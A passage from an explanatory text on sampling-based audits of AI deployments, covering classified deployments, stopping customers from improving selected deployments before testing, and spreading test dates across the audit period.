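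An auditor without security clearance should remove classified deployments from the population before drawing the sample and, if secrecy rules allow, report how many there are. If 40 of the 2,000 were classified, the sample would support a statement about only the other 1,960, and all 40 classified deployments could be failing. A government could have its own cleared assessors test those separately.

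A customer that knows its deployment has been selected can improve it before the test. The EU's platform rules require auditors to choose the sample without interference from the company being audited. An AI auditor should do the same, and should draw random numbers only after the provider has fixed its list of deployments. If its contracts permit, the provider can immediately save a copy of each selected configuration without telling the customer. The auditor then tests the copy and later checks whether the live deployment still matches it.

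Customers also change their deployments for innocent reasons, so a sample drawn on one day in March may be out of date by June. The PCAOB recommends choosing items from the whole period under audit. For a sample of 59, this means testing about five deployments a month for a year, on days the customers don't know in advance.
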